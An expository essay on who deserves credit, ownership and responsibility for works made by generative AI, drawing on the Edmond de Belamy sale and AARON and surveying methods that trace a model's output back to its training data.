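# Tracing Generated Works to People: Authorship, Taste, Credit and Responsibility in Generative AI

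## How a generated work is made, and who has a hand in it

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, pictures, music, video or computer code in response to a request. ChatGPT, which writes, and Midjourney, which makes pictures, are well-known examples. Each such product is built around a generative model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to a great many examples. Early artificial intelligence programs mostly followed explicit rules supplied by their designers. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) traces the move from those programs to ones that infer patterns from data.

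The move from written rules to fitted numbers makes authorship harder to trace. If a program follows written rules, one can in principle find the person who wrote the rule behind a given result. A program that runs on billions of fitted numbers has no such rule, and the people who shaped the result worked over several years in several organisations, mostly without knowing of one another.

Suppose a small town wants a poster for its jazz festival. Thirty programmers at a company have built an image model. They trained it on 2 billion captioned pictures and then tuned it with ratings from 10,000 people. A user types "a heron playing the double bass, in the style of a 1950s travel poster". The model produces 100 pictures, and one ends up on the town's walls.

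This example is invented, but the sizes are roughly right. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 authors and describes an image model trained on 220 million samples. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Mage Team began with 1.2 billion captioned pictures.

### From other people's pictures to a model

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, by the machine-learning researchers Lee and Cooper and the legal scholar Grimmelmann, divides the making of such works into a "supply chain" of eight stages. People create expressive works. Somebody turns those works into computer-readable data, and somebody gathers the data into a dataset. A developer trains a model on the dataset, and that developer or another trains it further for a narrower purpose. Somebody releases the model or builds it into a service, and users generate outputs with it. Developers also align the model, adjusting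 it towards what they and their users want. Outputs can become training data for the next model, so the stages form a loop. The list has no separate stages for choosing among outputs, retouching them or publishing them, and making the poster requires all three.

The chain starts with illustrators, photographers and designers, most of whom could not have foreseen the heron. The designer of a 1950s airline poster, for example, was trying to meet the airline's needs. As Lee and colleagues point out, people have mostly made their works with no thought of machine learning, and they are part of the chain whether they like it or not. A few people now make pictures or labels specifically for training, and they at least know what the work is for.

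Other people then assemble the dataset, and sometimes they work outside the company. LAION, a non-profit organisation, compiled the image collections used to train Stable Diffusion. People cannot look at 2 billion pictures, so they write filters. Chen and colleagues removed every picture that scored below 60 on an automatic measure of aesthetic quality. Microsoft's team tightened its filters as training went on, cutting the dataset from 1.2 billion pictures to 600 million, then 300 million, then 150 million for the last round. Software often writes the captions too. The 800 million images used to train *Lens* (2026), another image model, include posters and graphic designs from a private collection, and the language model GPT-4.1 described each one. The people who set a filter can predict general tendencies in the model's output, such as fewer watermarks and murky photographs, but not any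 particular picture.

The programmers' own code lays out the structure of the model and carries out the training. The structure is a network with a very large number of adjustable connections, and the number attached to each connection is a parameter. Before training, the parameters hold nothing useful.

Most image models are then trained by a method called diffusion. The program takes a captioned picture and adds random speckle, called noise, step by step until the picture looks like television static. The network tries to remove the noise a little at a time, using the caption as a guide. The program compares the attempt with the original and adjusts all the parameters so that the next attempt will come slightly closer. It repeats this over the whole dataset in a long first round of training called pre-training.

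No programmer sets a parameter by hand. People monitor training through overall measures of quality, and Lee and colleagues stress that they may pause it to change the data or the settings. The finished parameters don't have room to store all the training pictures. Microsoft's model has about 4 billion parameters for its 1.2 billion pictures, or about three per picture. Models can still reproduce certain training pictures closely.

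A pre-trained model imitates both the good and the bad in its data, so developers usually train it further on judgments of quality. In the simplest arrangement, people compare several outputs. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a process in which the model produced five candidates for each request, and professional annotators marked the best one and the failures. Companies often hire outside firms for this work, and the firms' raters follow the company's written guidance, so a rating may reflect the rater's taste or the company's. Some developers use no human raters at this stage. Microsoft's team got its ratings from a text-reading program and a general-purpose AI model that worked through a checklist.

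In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show how the number of human votes used in tuning affects an image model. They work with Arena, a website where visitors compare pictures from two unnamed models and vote for one. The team fitted a reward model, a second model that predicts such votes, and used its scores to tune the image model. Judged by another AI model, the tuned version beat the untuned one in 53.7% of comparisons when the scores were based on about 10,000 votes, and in 64.2% when they were based on 5.6 million. The team ran each version only once, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Since millions of additional votes raised the win rate by only about ten percentage points, one vote more or less would almost certainly have made no measurable difference.

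Raters cannot foresee what their votes will add up to, either. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of an early version and found that it kept drifting into photographic realism. One request was for the storybook style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's illustrator, which the tuned model lost and the untuned model had kept. No voter had asked for this drift. It presumably came from many mild preferences for polished, lifelike pictures, although the experiment does not isolate the cause. The festival poster's 1950s look could be lost in the same way, even though none of the 10,000 raters would have had travel posters in mind.

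### From a request to a poster on the wall

Most people use a model through a service that a company has built around it. The user writes a prompt, which describes the wanted result. Many services add their own instructions to the prompt, and some filter the model's output. Ban and colleagues had a language model expand every test prompt before the image model received it, following the official rewriting instructions for each image model. A fourteen-word prompt about a heron might become a paragraph about evening light and flat colour, mostly in words that the user did not write and may never see.

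Chance also helps determine the output. A prompt has many reasonable answers, and the model's parameters amount to a table of their odds, far too large to write out. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a text model completing "In the summer, I like to go to the" will give "beach" and "pool" good odds and "slopes" poor ones. The program then draws an answer at random according to the odds, which is called sampling. An image model samples by starting from random noise and removing it in steps (50 in one of the models that Ban and colleagues tuned), guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture.

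The model gives picture x the probability p<sub>θ</sub>(x | c) for prompt c, where θ stands for all the model's parameters. The developer's training run fixed θ, using data that other people made. The user, and perhaps a rewriting program, supplied c. A random number then determined which x came out. Beforehand, the user could foresee a heron, a double bass and something of the 1950s, but not the tilt of the neck, the colour of the sky or the amount of empty space.

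Next, a person or a model has to choose one of the generated images. Image services commonly offer four at a time, which a person can take in at a glance. Comparing a hundred is more work, so the user may let a scorer, a model that gives each picture a number, rank the pictures most likely to be liked at the top or make the choice itself. The user might then crop the chosen picture, repaint a botched foot and set the festival's dates in a proper typeface, or might leave it unchanged. Finally, the festival committee approves the poster and a printer prints it.

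People later in the chain can therefore foresee more of the finished picture, but they don't necessarily contribute more to it. The illustrators did the most to determine what a 1950s travel poster from this model could look like, but they could not foresee the poster at all. The committee saw every detail of the finished poster, but may have contributed only its approval. Lee and colleagues treat the chain as an example of the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a result, making it hard to hold any of them responsible. They add that a company that trains a model and another that later retrains it can differ in what they know, control and intend, so a lawyer may have to judge each company's conduct separately.

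### Four questions that people run together

Arguments over who "really" made such a poster often confuse four questions. Influence concerns how different the poster would have been without a given contribution. Credit concerns who deserves praise and recognition for the poster. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the poster if it does harm or breaks a promise. Ownership concerns who holds legal rights in it, such as the right to stop others from copying it. Cases from long before generative AI show that any two of these questions can have different answers.

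Someone or something can influence a result without deserving credit for it, owning it or being responsible for it. The cold, wet summer of 1816 kept Mary Shelley and her friends indoors by Lake Geneva, where they began writing ghost stories, one of which became *Frankenstein*. The weather had a large influence on the book but deserves no credit for it. Elizabeth Siddal lay in a bath of water so that John Everett Millais could paint her as the drowning Ophelia. The painting would look different without her, but she owned no part of it. Similarly, a driving instructor is not to blame if a former pupil drives a getaway car ten years later.

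Responsibility, credit and ownership can also belong to different people. A newspaper editor may have to answer for a columnist's libel without earning credit for the prose. A staff illustrator deserves credit for the company mascot she draws, but her employer owns the drawing. A woman who inherits the copyright in a pamphlet her grandfather wrote to start a riot is not responsible for the riot.

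The four questions can also have different answers for the heron. A dead poster designer might turn out to have influenced it more than anyone living, but that alone would not make the designer's heirs its owners. If the picture happens to copy another festival's emblem, the committee that put it up may be held responsible for a resemblance that nobody intended. Lee and colleagues list four candidates for ownership: the people whose works were in the training data, a company somewhere in the chain, the user, or no one. They conclude that no single answer fits every generated work, because the outcome depends on legal tests of authorship and on what each party did.

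### Where does anyone's taste come in?

A painter's taste shows in individual choices. If someone had painted the heron by hand, a critic could point to the neck and say that the painter wanted it long and a little comic. The painter might not have been able to explain why, but the curve of the neck would still have been a person's choice.

The matching choice behind the generated poster is hard to find. The programmers' code is general. Lee and colleagues note that the same design and training method can produce a program that tells cats from dogs or one that tells birds from aeroplanes, depending only on its training pictures. Each picture used to train the image model was one of 2 billion. Each rating changed the model by an amount too small to detect, and the rater was looking at something else. The user's fourteen words did not specify the neck. If a scorer picked the winner, no person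 compared the 100 herons either.

It seems too quick to conclude that the poster contains nobody's taste, because its palette and composition, which some people will like better than others do, came from somewhere. Removing one travel poster from the training data would probably leave the heron looking the same, but removing all of them would change it. Contributions that are negligible individually can therefore be decisive together. It is unclear whether the taste of a crowd, averaged by a program, still counts as the taste of anyone in it. The Beskow case suggests that it may not, since the average drifted in a direction no voter had chosen.

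Critics discuss a film's taste with some confidence even though hundreds of people work on it. A costume designer chose the hat, an editor chose the cut, and a director could have overruled either of them. By contrast, nobody had chosen the tilt of the heron's neck before the user saw it, and nobody chose it afterward if the user let the software pick and sent the file straight to the printer.

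## What the programmers decide

Some programs contain their makers' taste in identifiable lines of code. A clear example is AARON, a drawing program that the British painter Harold Cohen began around 1973 and kept rewriting for decades. AARON followed rules that Cohen wrote and used no training data.

*How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden* (Cohen, 1988) describes a version of AARON with about 14,000 lines of code. Files outside the main program stated that a human figure has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. Others called for "some" trees or people, which could mean any number from zero to four, and the program often picked at random within such limits. AARON put each figure or plant wherever it found space. To draw a figure, it built an invisible stick figure and traced an outline around it, staying close and correcting the line often for a hand, but keeping farther away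 and correcting it only now and then for a thigh. The hands look more careful than the thighs because Cohen wanted them that way and set the distances to match.

AARON could not erase, so it had to draw nearer things first, and Cohen wrote rules for working out which things were nearer. *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (Cohen, 1994) gives a simplified rule for a figure facing the viewer. If the left wrist is closer than the left elbow, the elbow is closer than the left shoulder, and the wrist is to the right of the left shoulder and no higher than the right shoulder, then the arm hides the torso and AARON draws the arm first. Cohen had taught painting students for years that brightness matters more than hue, and in 1992 he applied this to AARON by building its colouring around brightness.

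Changes to AARON's code could change the style of its drawings. In an early experiment Cohen, who wrote nearly all of the code, had AARON draw animals by tracing around stick figures, and he thought the results looked like African rock art. When he changed the hidden figures to allow for the bulk of an animal's body, the drawings came to resemble the cave paintings of northern Europe. But Cohen called it "meaningless" to ask how much any one design decision was responsible for a result, because so many of them interacted. He thought the drawings looked consistent because his own habits were, and he expected that a similar program by someone else would produce drawings that looked different.

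A maker can also write rules for people to follow. The American artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out. For one from 1971, they had to place fifty points at random, spread evenly over a wall, and connect all of them with straight lines. Fifty points make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so the instruction fixes the number of lines, but the people at the wall decide where the points go. In *Demystifying Generative Autonomy*, Bauman (2024) groups LeWitt's wall drawings with art made by algorithms, since in both the artist writes rules and leaves some of the result to chance or to other people.

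LeWitt could revise his instructions after seeing a wall, and most artists who wrote code could throw away the pictures they disliked. Tyler Hobbs, an American artist, made about 200 images with a 2017 program and showed 10. *The Rise of Long-Form Generative Art* (Hobbs, 2021) describes a newer practice in which the artist cannot discard pictures. The artist stores a program on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can alter, and sets how many pictures it may produce, typically 500 to 1,000. Each purchase runs the program once, and the buyer gets whatever comes out. Hobbs's own *Fidenza* produced 999 pictures this way. Because he could not hide the weak ones, he spent about two months beforehand generating large batches, looking for the worst pictures and changing the program to improve or prevent them. He was still exercising taste, but he applied it to the whole range of possible pictures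 by changing the code.

### Code without a subject

The thirty programmers behind the festival poster wrote nothing like Cohen's rule about the wrist. They chose an architecture, which is the layout of the network, a loss function, which is the formula that measures how badly the network is doing, and a learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Before diffusion took over, many artists used a different design, the generative adversarial network or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Its loss function is short enough to print:

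min<sub>G</sub> max<sub>D</sub> E<sub>x</sub>[log D(x)] + E<sub>z</sub>[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator, D, gives any picture a probability of being real. A real picture from the training data is x, and E means an average. Training adjusts D to make the total large, which happens when D scores real pictures high and generated ones low. It adjusts G to make the total small, which happens when D scores generated pictures as real. Neither the formula nor a learning rate of 0.0002 specifies a subject, period or palette. The generator moves towards whatever kind of picture is used as x, such as portraits or kitchens.

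One can test this by changing the pictures while keeping the code fixed, then changing the code while keeping the pictures fixed, and seeing which change alters the style.

Robbie Barrat, an artist and programmer then just out of high school, repeatedly swapped the images he trained his program on. Bailey (2018) reports in *AI Art Just Got Awesome* that Barrat used the same program for a set of nudes and a set of landscapes. He also trained a smaller model on about 14,000 landscape paintings, then very briefly on about 400 abstract ones, and it began producing abstract landscapes. According to the notes with Barrat's published code, a user changes the subject by setting a single variable to "landscape" or another genre, and a script then collects paintings of that kind to train on.

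Clean examples of the reverse swap are harder to find. Barrat's older models could not make pictures more than 128 pixels wide, and a newer training method gave him much larger ones, so the code certainly affected the finish. It also affected the nudes, which came out as surreal blobs of flesh. According to Barrat, the discriminator accepted the blobs as real, so training never pushed the generator further. The melted look that people associate with GAN art therefore comes partly from the method. These are an artist's observations, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that the pictures determine subject, period and palette, while the code determines how well or how strangely the model renders them.

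Programmers can, however, write a preference into the loss function. The Christie's article *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence* describes a system that Ahmed Elgammal of Rutgers University built to produce novelty. Its discriminator also sorts pictures by style, and the loss function penalises the generator for any picture that is easy to sort. The training paintings ran from the 14th century onward, yet much of the output was abstract. Elgammal thought the algorithm had picked up the direction in which art history moves. A simpler explanation may be that figurative pictures are easier to assign to a period, and the extra term penalises pictures that are easy to classify. Either way, the preference written into the code affected the output.

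### *Edmond de Belamy*

On 25 October 2018 Christie's sold a smudged portrait of a portly man in a dark frockcoat for $432,500, against an estimate of $7,000 to $10,000. The canvas carries the GAN formula in the corner where a painter would sign. The sellers were Obvious, a Paris collective of three friends, Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier, who had been telling journalists that creativity "isn't only for humans". Christie's wrote that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind".

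Barrat, by then 19, put the portrait next to pictures from a network he had published the year before and asked on Twitter whether Obvious had just used his network. His own code was adapted from other people's work. Goodfellow's group had published the method, and the researcher Soumith Chintala had published a program for DCGAN, an image-making version of it. Barrat doubled the width of the pictures Chintala's program made and added a script that collects paintings from the website WikiArt. He also posted several models he had already trained.

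In an interview, Bailey's *The Truth Behind Christie's $432K AI Art Sale* (2018), Caselles-Dupré said that Obvious used Barrat's script to collect portraits from WikiArt but trained its own model with a different version of DCGAN from Chintala. He said the group removed unsuitable pictures, such as those with two faces, tried several programs for enlarging the results, and chose what to print. Christie's says there were 15,000 portraits, from the 14th to the 20th century.

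Tom White, another artist, ran Barrat's trained model and got pictures almost exactly like the one at Christie's. But the same design trained on portraits from the same website ought to give similar pictures even if Caselles-Dupré's account is entirely true, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the Christie's picture came from Barrat's model. The source matters because Barrat's notes ask people to credit him for the output of his trained models and not to sell it. Someone who took only the code and trained a new model would not be selling that output.

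The two sides also disagreed about permission. Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500 As Controversy Swirls Over Creators' Use* reproduces an exchange from April 2018 in which Barrat told Obvious that they were welcome to use his code and owed him no credit. He later said that he had thought theirs was an open-source project, and that he withdrew his permission when he learned they were selling the pictures. According to tweets quoted in Fortune (2018), he had asked for credit a few weeks after the April exchange, when he first saw the images for sale. Christie's replied that Obvious had credited him in an online post, on a panel and in the catalogue entry.

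Mario Klingemann, a German artist who works with GANs, told Bailey that Barrat had done "two thirds of the work", and elsewhere the same month he suggested 90 percent. His reasons are more useful than either figure, since neither is a measurement. He credited Barrat with curating the training pictures, training the model and putting it online. He compared Goodfellow's GAN to a brush or to Photoshop, and thought its inventor deserved a polite mention but no artistic credit. So even Klingemann, who defended Barrat, based the claim mostly on the data and the training, and very little on having written code.

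Barrat told Bailey, in *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think* (2018), that he was not too bothered about missing out on credit, since others had used GANs in art before him, but he minded that "uninspired" work was getting the publicity. Caselles-Dupré admitted that the slogan about creativity had been a big mistake. When Christie's asked him who the artist was, he gave two answers: the machine, if the artist is whoever creates the image, and Obvious, if the artist is whoever has the vision and wants to share it. TechnoLlama's *Do androids dream of electric creativity?* argues that the debate mixed up software, data and the finished artwork. An open-source licence lets other people run the software, but it does not determine who deserves praise for a picture. Psychologists have since run experiments on whom the public credits.

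### What developers choose on purpose

Elsewhere in a company, people do make choices that aim at a certain kind of output, including which data to use. Alex Estorick, who edits the digital-art magazine *Right Click Save*, writes that artists who code shape a space of outputs, while those who use machine learning curate a space of inputs. The musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst built an image model as an artwork for the 2024 Whitney Biennial, and Dryhurst compares the trial and error of choosing inputs for a model with Hobbs's work on an algorithm. At that scale, selecting data can express a person's taste much as Cohen's rules did. A developer with 2 billion pictures has to rely on filters, which express taste far less precisely.

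Developers also tell raters what to prefer. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them written instructions to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these conflicted, raters were to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Identifiable people chose these priorities, which slightly affected every later answer.

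Some developers now publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then the user's requests. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, apply no matter who is asking. Users can change the defaults for matters like tone. A specification can determine whether a model will write a certain poem at all, and whether it will flatter the person who asked, but the images, the rhythm and the last line depend on training and chance. A specification also states aims that a model can fail to meet, whereas AARON's code contains the rules that the program carries out.

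### Is the programmer the author?

The legal scholar Samantha Fink Hedrick lists six possible answers to the question of who should own a computer-generated work: the AI, the programmer, the user, the owner of the data, some of these jointly, or nobody. Hedrick mainly wants to show that people can still have a claim to a picture when they use an algorithm to make it, but also makes a full case for the programmer. The programmer picks the type of model, sets its objective, tunes it, selects the training data and decides when it is ready. If a programmer uses an algorithm to write a 100-page romance set in Paris about a café owner, Hedrick argues that the expression still derives from the programmer, because the programmer's parameters and data guided every word. The programmer can claim accidental results too, since the law lets an artist claim a variation caused by a clap of thunder. Rewarding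 programmers also encourages them to build more such systems.

The romance example makes the case look easier than it usually is, because that programmer wants a particular book, while the people who built the poster's model had no particular picture in mind. The artist startled by thunder sees the slip and decides to keep it, but the model's programmers never saw the heron. Hedrick's list of the programmer's choices includes the training data, which on Barrat's evidence accounts for most of the style. At a large company, different teams may choose the data and write the network code, and neither made the training pictures.

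Ginsburg and Budiardjo propose a stricter test in *Authors and Machines*. An author must conceive a work and either execute it or direct its execution. Conceiving a work means forming a detailed creative plan, not just a general idea. When Saint-Exupéry's Little Prince says "Draw me a sheep", the pilot who draws it is the author, because the boy supplied only an idea. The output of an ordinary tool reflects its user's creative contribution, while the output of a "fully-generative" machine, which produces a work at the push of a button, reflects its designer's. The output of a "partially-generative" machine combines the designer's contribution with the user's instructions. If neither person contributed enough to the conception and execution, the work has no author.

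AARON fits the fully-generative category well. In 1988 it could not take instructions, so no user shared the credit with Cohen. An image model that takes prompts is partially generative, and its programmers have a weaker claim to an image than the Little Prince had to the drawing of a sheep, since he at least asked for it. Ginsburg and Budiardjo say that even the most sophisticated machines follow processes that their programmers designed entirely. That describes AARON better than it describes a trained model, because people design the training procedure but not the resulting parameters.

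Hobbs could not foresee his individual pictures either. Manovich says of such work in *Seven Worlds of Digital Art* that nobody, including the artist, sees an individual picture before it exists. But the artist sets the range of variation, and Hobbs spent two months finding out what was in his range and removing what he disliked. The programmers of an image model cannot survey its range in that way, because the range depends on what users type.

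## Tracing an output back to its training data

Barrat swapped whole collections of pictures, so his experiments don't show what any single picture contributed. The designer of a 1956 airline poster that was among the 2 billion training pictures behind the heron might want to know how the poster affected it. The festival committee might want a list of the pictures that shaped the heron most. Researchers call this problem training data attribution.

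### Leave one out and train again

Most methods for tracing an output back to its training data define influence as a counterfactual. The influence of example i on an output is the difference between what the model produces when trained on all the data and what it produces when retrained from the start without example i.

A model with only one parameter makes the definition concrete. Suppose that "training" means taking the mean m of n numbers. The numbers add up to nm, so without the number x the mean is (nm − x)/(n − 1). Subtracting the old mean leaves a shift of

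(m − x)/(n − 1).

With n = 1,000, m = 5 and x = 105, the shift is −100/999, or about −0.1. An outlier 21 times the average moves the result by about 2 percent, and a number near 5 hardly moves it.

To calculate a training example's influence by subtraction, researchers first need to represent the output as a number. They usually use the model's loss on the output, which measures how badly a language model predicts a sentence or how badly a diffusion model removes noise from a picture. The lower the loss, the more readily the model produces the output. An influence score for a generated picture of a heron therefore measures how much likelier a training picture made that heron, not how its neck would have looked without the training picture.

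Retraining for each of 2 billion pictures would take 2 billion training runs, which would last 63 years even if each run took one second instead of days or weeks. Randomness is another obstacle. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that two runs on identical data give different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary by chance. This variation can easily hide the effect of one picture. One can average over many runs, but the result then describes the training procedure in general, not the model that made the heron. Ilyas and Engstrom instead hold the starting parameters and the order fixed, so that only the data can change the outcome.

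### Estimating the effect without retraining

The oldest shortcut is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied to neural networks. It starts from a tiny change. Reduce the weight of example i in training by a hair, calculate how the finished model would respond, and extrapolate in a straight line to a weight of zero. The estimated change in an output f when example i goes is

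(1/n) ∇f(θ)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L<sub>i</sub>(θ).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ∇L<sub>i</sub>(θ) is the gradient of the loss on example i, a list of how fast that loss rises as each parameter increases. Training on i pushed the parameters against this gradient, so removing i pushes them back along it. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss over all the examples curves in every direction. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples keep the parameters from moving far, and where it is nearly flat, the parameters move more. Multiplying by the inverse, H<sup>−1</sup>, converts the push into a movement. The gradient of the output, ∇f(θ), converts that movement into a change in the output (the T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results). The factor 1/n is there because i was one of n examples.

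The mean of 1,000 numbers is a good check of the formula. The mean is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)², so if the mean is 5, the gradient for x = 105 is 5 − 105 = −100. The curvature is 1, and the output is θ itself, with a gradient of 1. The formula gives −100/1,000 = −0.1 as the change in the mean when 105 is removed, and the exact change is −0.1001.

When f is the model's confidence in an answer, a positive score for an example means that the model would be less confident without it, and a negative score means that the model would be more confident (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*).

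The formula assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl and that training has reached the bottom, but a large neural network's loss has many dips. The Hessian also has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 16 quintillion for Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter image model. Koh and Liang found that approximations could still be informative where the assumptions fail, and later researchers reduced the computation they need. EK-FAC approximates the curvature one layer of the network at a time, and TRAK uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters. Their speed tests scored only 512 training passages per run, though, while a real model learns from billions.

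*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, changing its weight slightly, and replacing part of the training mixture. These are different counterfactuals, and a good estimate of one may be a poor estimate of another. The influence function strictly estimates the effect of a slight change in weight, but people use the result to talk about removal.

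Trajectory methods follow the whole training run, while an influence function uses only the finished model. The simplest trajectory method, TracIn, compares the gradient for a training example with the gradient for the output at several checkpoints saved during training. If the two point the same way, learning from the example also made the output more likely. TracIn adds up this agreement across the checkpoints.

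Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the influence function exactly, without an approximate Hessian. It computes how fast the output would change as the weight of each training example changed. It starts from the finished model's output and works backward through the training run. At each step, it calculates how the examples used there moved the parameters and how much that movement affected the output. It then adds up the contributions from all the steps. The only approximation left is that the effect of removing an example entirely is extrapolated linearly from the effect of a tiny change in its weight.

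However, MAGIC has to repeat all this for every output, each time using three to five times as much computation as training the model. That took 15 minutes on one processor for a small image classifier. Tracing the heron in the festival poster would take several times the computation used to train the image model. The method also needs a training run that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard ones don't. One workaround is to start tracing after a few hundred steps, but this leaves out data used before that point.

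Other researchers do retrain the model, many times, each time on a different random subset of the data. They record the output of interest from each run and fit a formula that predicts that output based on which examples were in the subset. Liu and colleagues put Datamodels and Simfluence in this family. Data Shapley also compares subsets, to value each example's contribution. Each subset requires another training run, which rules out the approach for a model as large as the one used for the poster.

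The method that needs the least computation is to search the training data for whatever looks most like the output. BM25, a formula from search engines, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Other programs turn each text or picture into a list of numbers and look for the lists closest to the output's. These searches don't examine the training run, so they cannot show what caused the output. A photograph of a heron would rank high for the festival poster even if the developer's filters had removed it before training. Travel posters with no birds in them might have influenced the picture more and still rank far lower.

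Developers can build a model so that its outputs are easier to trace. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. Each concept's contribution to an output can be calculated exactly. A user can also look up training data similar to any stretch of output, but similarity is weaker evidence of where the text came from than the concept contributions are of how the model produced it.

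Most of these ideas carry over to image models, because a diffusion model has a loss too. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) writes it, for a picture x with caption y, as

E<sub>t,ε</sub>[λ<sub>t</sub> ‖ε − ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t, c)‖²].

Here ε is the added noise, x<sub>t</sub> is the picture with noise at stage t, c is the caption in numerical form, and ε<sub>θ</sub> is the network's estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over noise and stages, with each stage weighted by λ<sub>t</sub>. *SurrogateSHAP* uses this set-up to attribute properties of the whole model to contributors, such as everyone who supplied a batch of pictures, rather than to single files.

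In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues at Sony (2026) train a copy of the model to unlearn a generated picture, then compare how the copy and the original handle each training picture, using the same noise for both. The training pictures on which the two differ most are the most likely influences. The researchers report beating earlier methods by a wide margin on three datasets. They also write that current methods are not reliable and robust enough for real-world use.

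### Checking the estimates

Since nobody can retrain a large model for every example, researchers test attribution methods on small ones, where the true answer is affordable.

One common test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing, say, 1 percent. They train a model on each subset and record its loss on a chosen test example, then have the attribution method predict those losses without training the models. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true losses, which is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. On a small image classifier, the attribution method MAGIC scored 0.96, while the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing.

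These results are impressive, but Ilyas and Engstrom measured the influence of only the examples used to fine-tune the language models, not the far larger body of pre-training text. The score also fell when they removed as much as 20 percent of the data, because a straight line fits large changes badly. The same happens even with the mean. If 100 of the 1,000 numbers were 105, removing them all would shift the mean by −11.1, but adding up the shifts of −0.1 from removing each one separately gives −10. This matters for the poster because the travel posters influenced it as a group.

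Removing random training data is also a poor test of a method's highest-ranked passages, which matter most to someone who wants credit. In the tail-patch test, researchers take the k training passages that a method ranks highest for an output, train the model for one more step on those passages alone, and measure how much the output's probability changes.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use this test on a method that, like Serrà and colleagues', works backward from the output. They hypothesize that influence is roughly symmetric, so if a training passage did much to shape a sentence, training on the sentence should noticeably change how the model handles the passage. For a generated sentence, they make two copies of the model and train each for ten steps, one to make the sentence more likely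 and the other to make it less likely. They then measure the loss of every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the difference between the two losses.

The team trained two small language models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts from Project Gutenberg, to look for sources of fact and of style separately. The table gives the percentage change in the probability of the output after one step on the top passage or the top 20 passages.

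| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko (text similarity) | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Bidirectional method | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

For facts, matching words was the best way to find the single most influential passage. For style, the bidirectional method did best as the list grew longer. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to many passages contributing to a style, while one passage can supply a fact, which fits the heron's 1950s look. The test has a weakness, since it measures the effect of adding passages a second time and counts changes in either direction. So the team also took four generated texts, removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for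 each, and trained the model again from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by the bidirectional method, at most 0.6 percent of the data, raised the loss on the texts more than removing those chosen by any other method. This is evidence of cause, though from only four texts.

Some of the errors come from the way methods model training. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that trajectory methods usually assume the simplest training rule, in which each step moves the parameters straight along the gradient. Developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale each parameter's step. Removing an example also changes those averages, and the older formulas miss this lingering effect. The team rewrote the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with the actual effect of skipping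 one example in one training step and then finishing the run. For a small GPT-2 model at a low learning rate, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

Bigger steps made the straight-line approximation worse, and the remaining errors accumulated over the rest of the run, so the team could trace an example from near the end of training much better than one from the beginning. The team did not test diffusion models, but if the pattern holds for them, a travel poster used only in the first weeks of training would be among the hardest pictures to trace.

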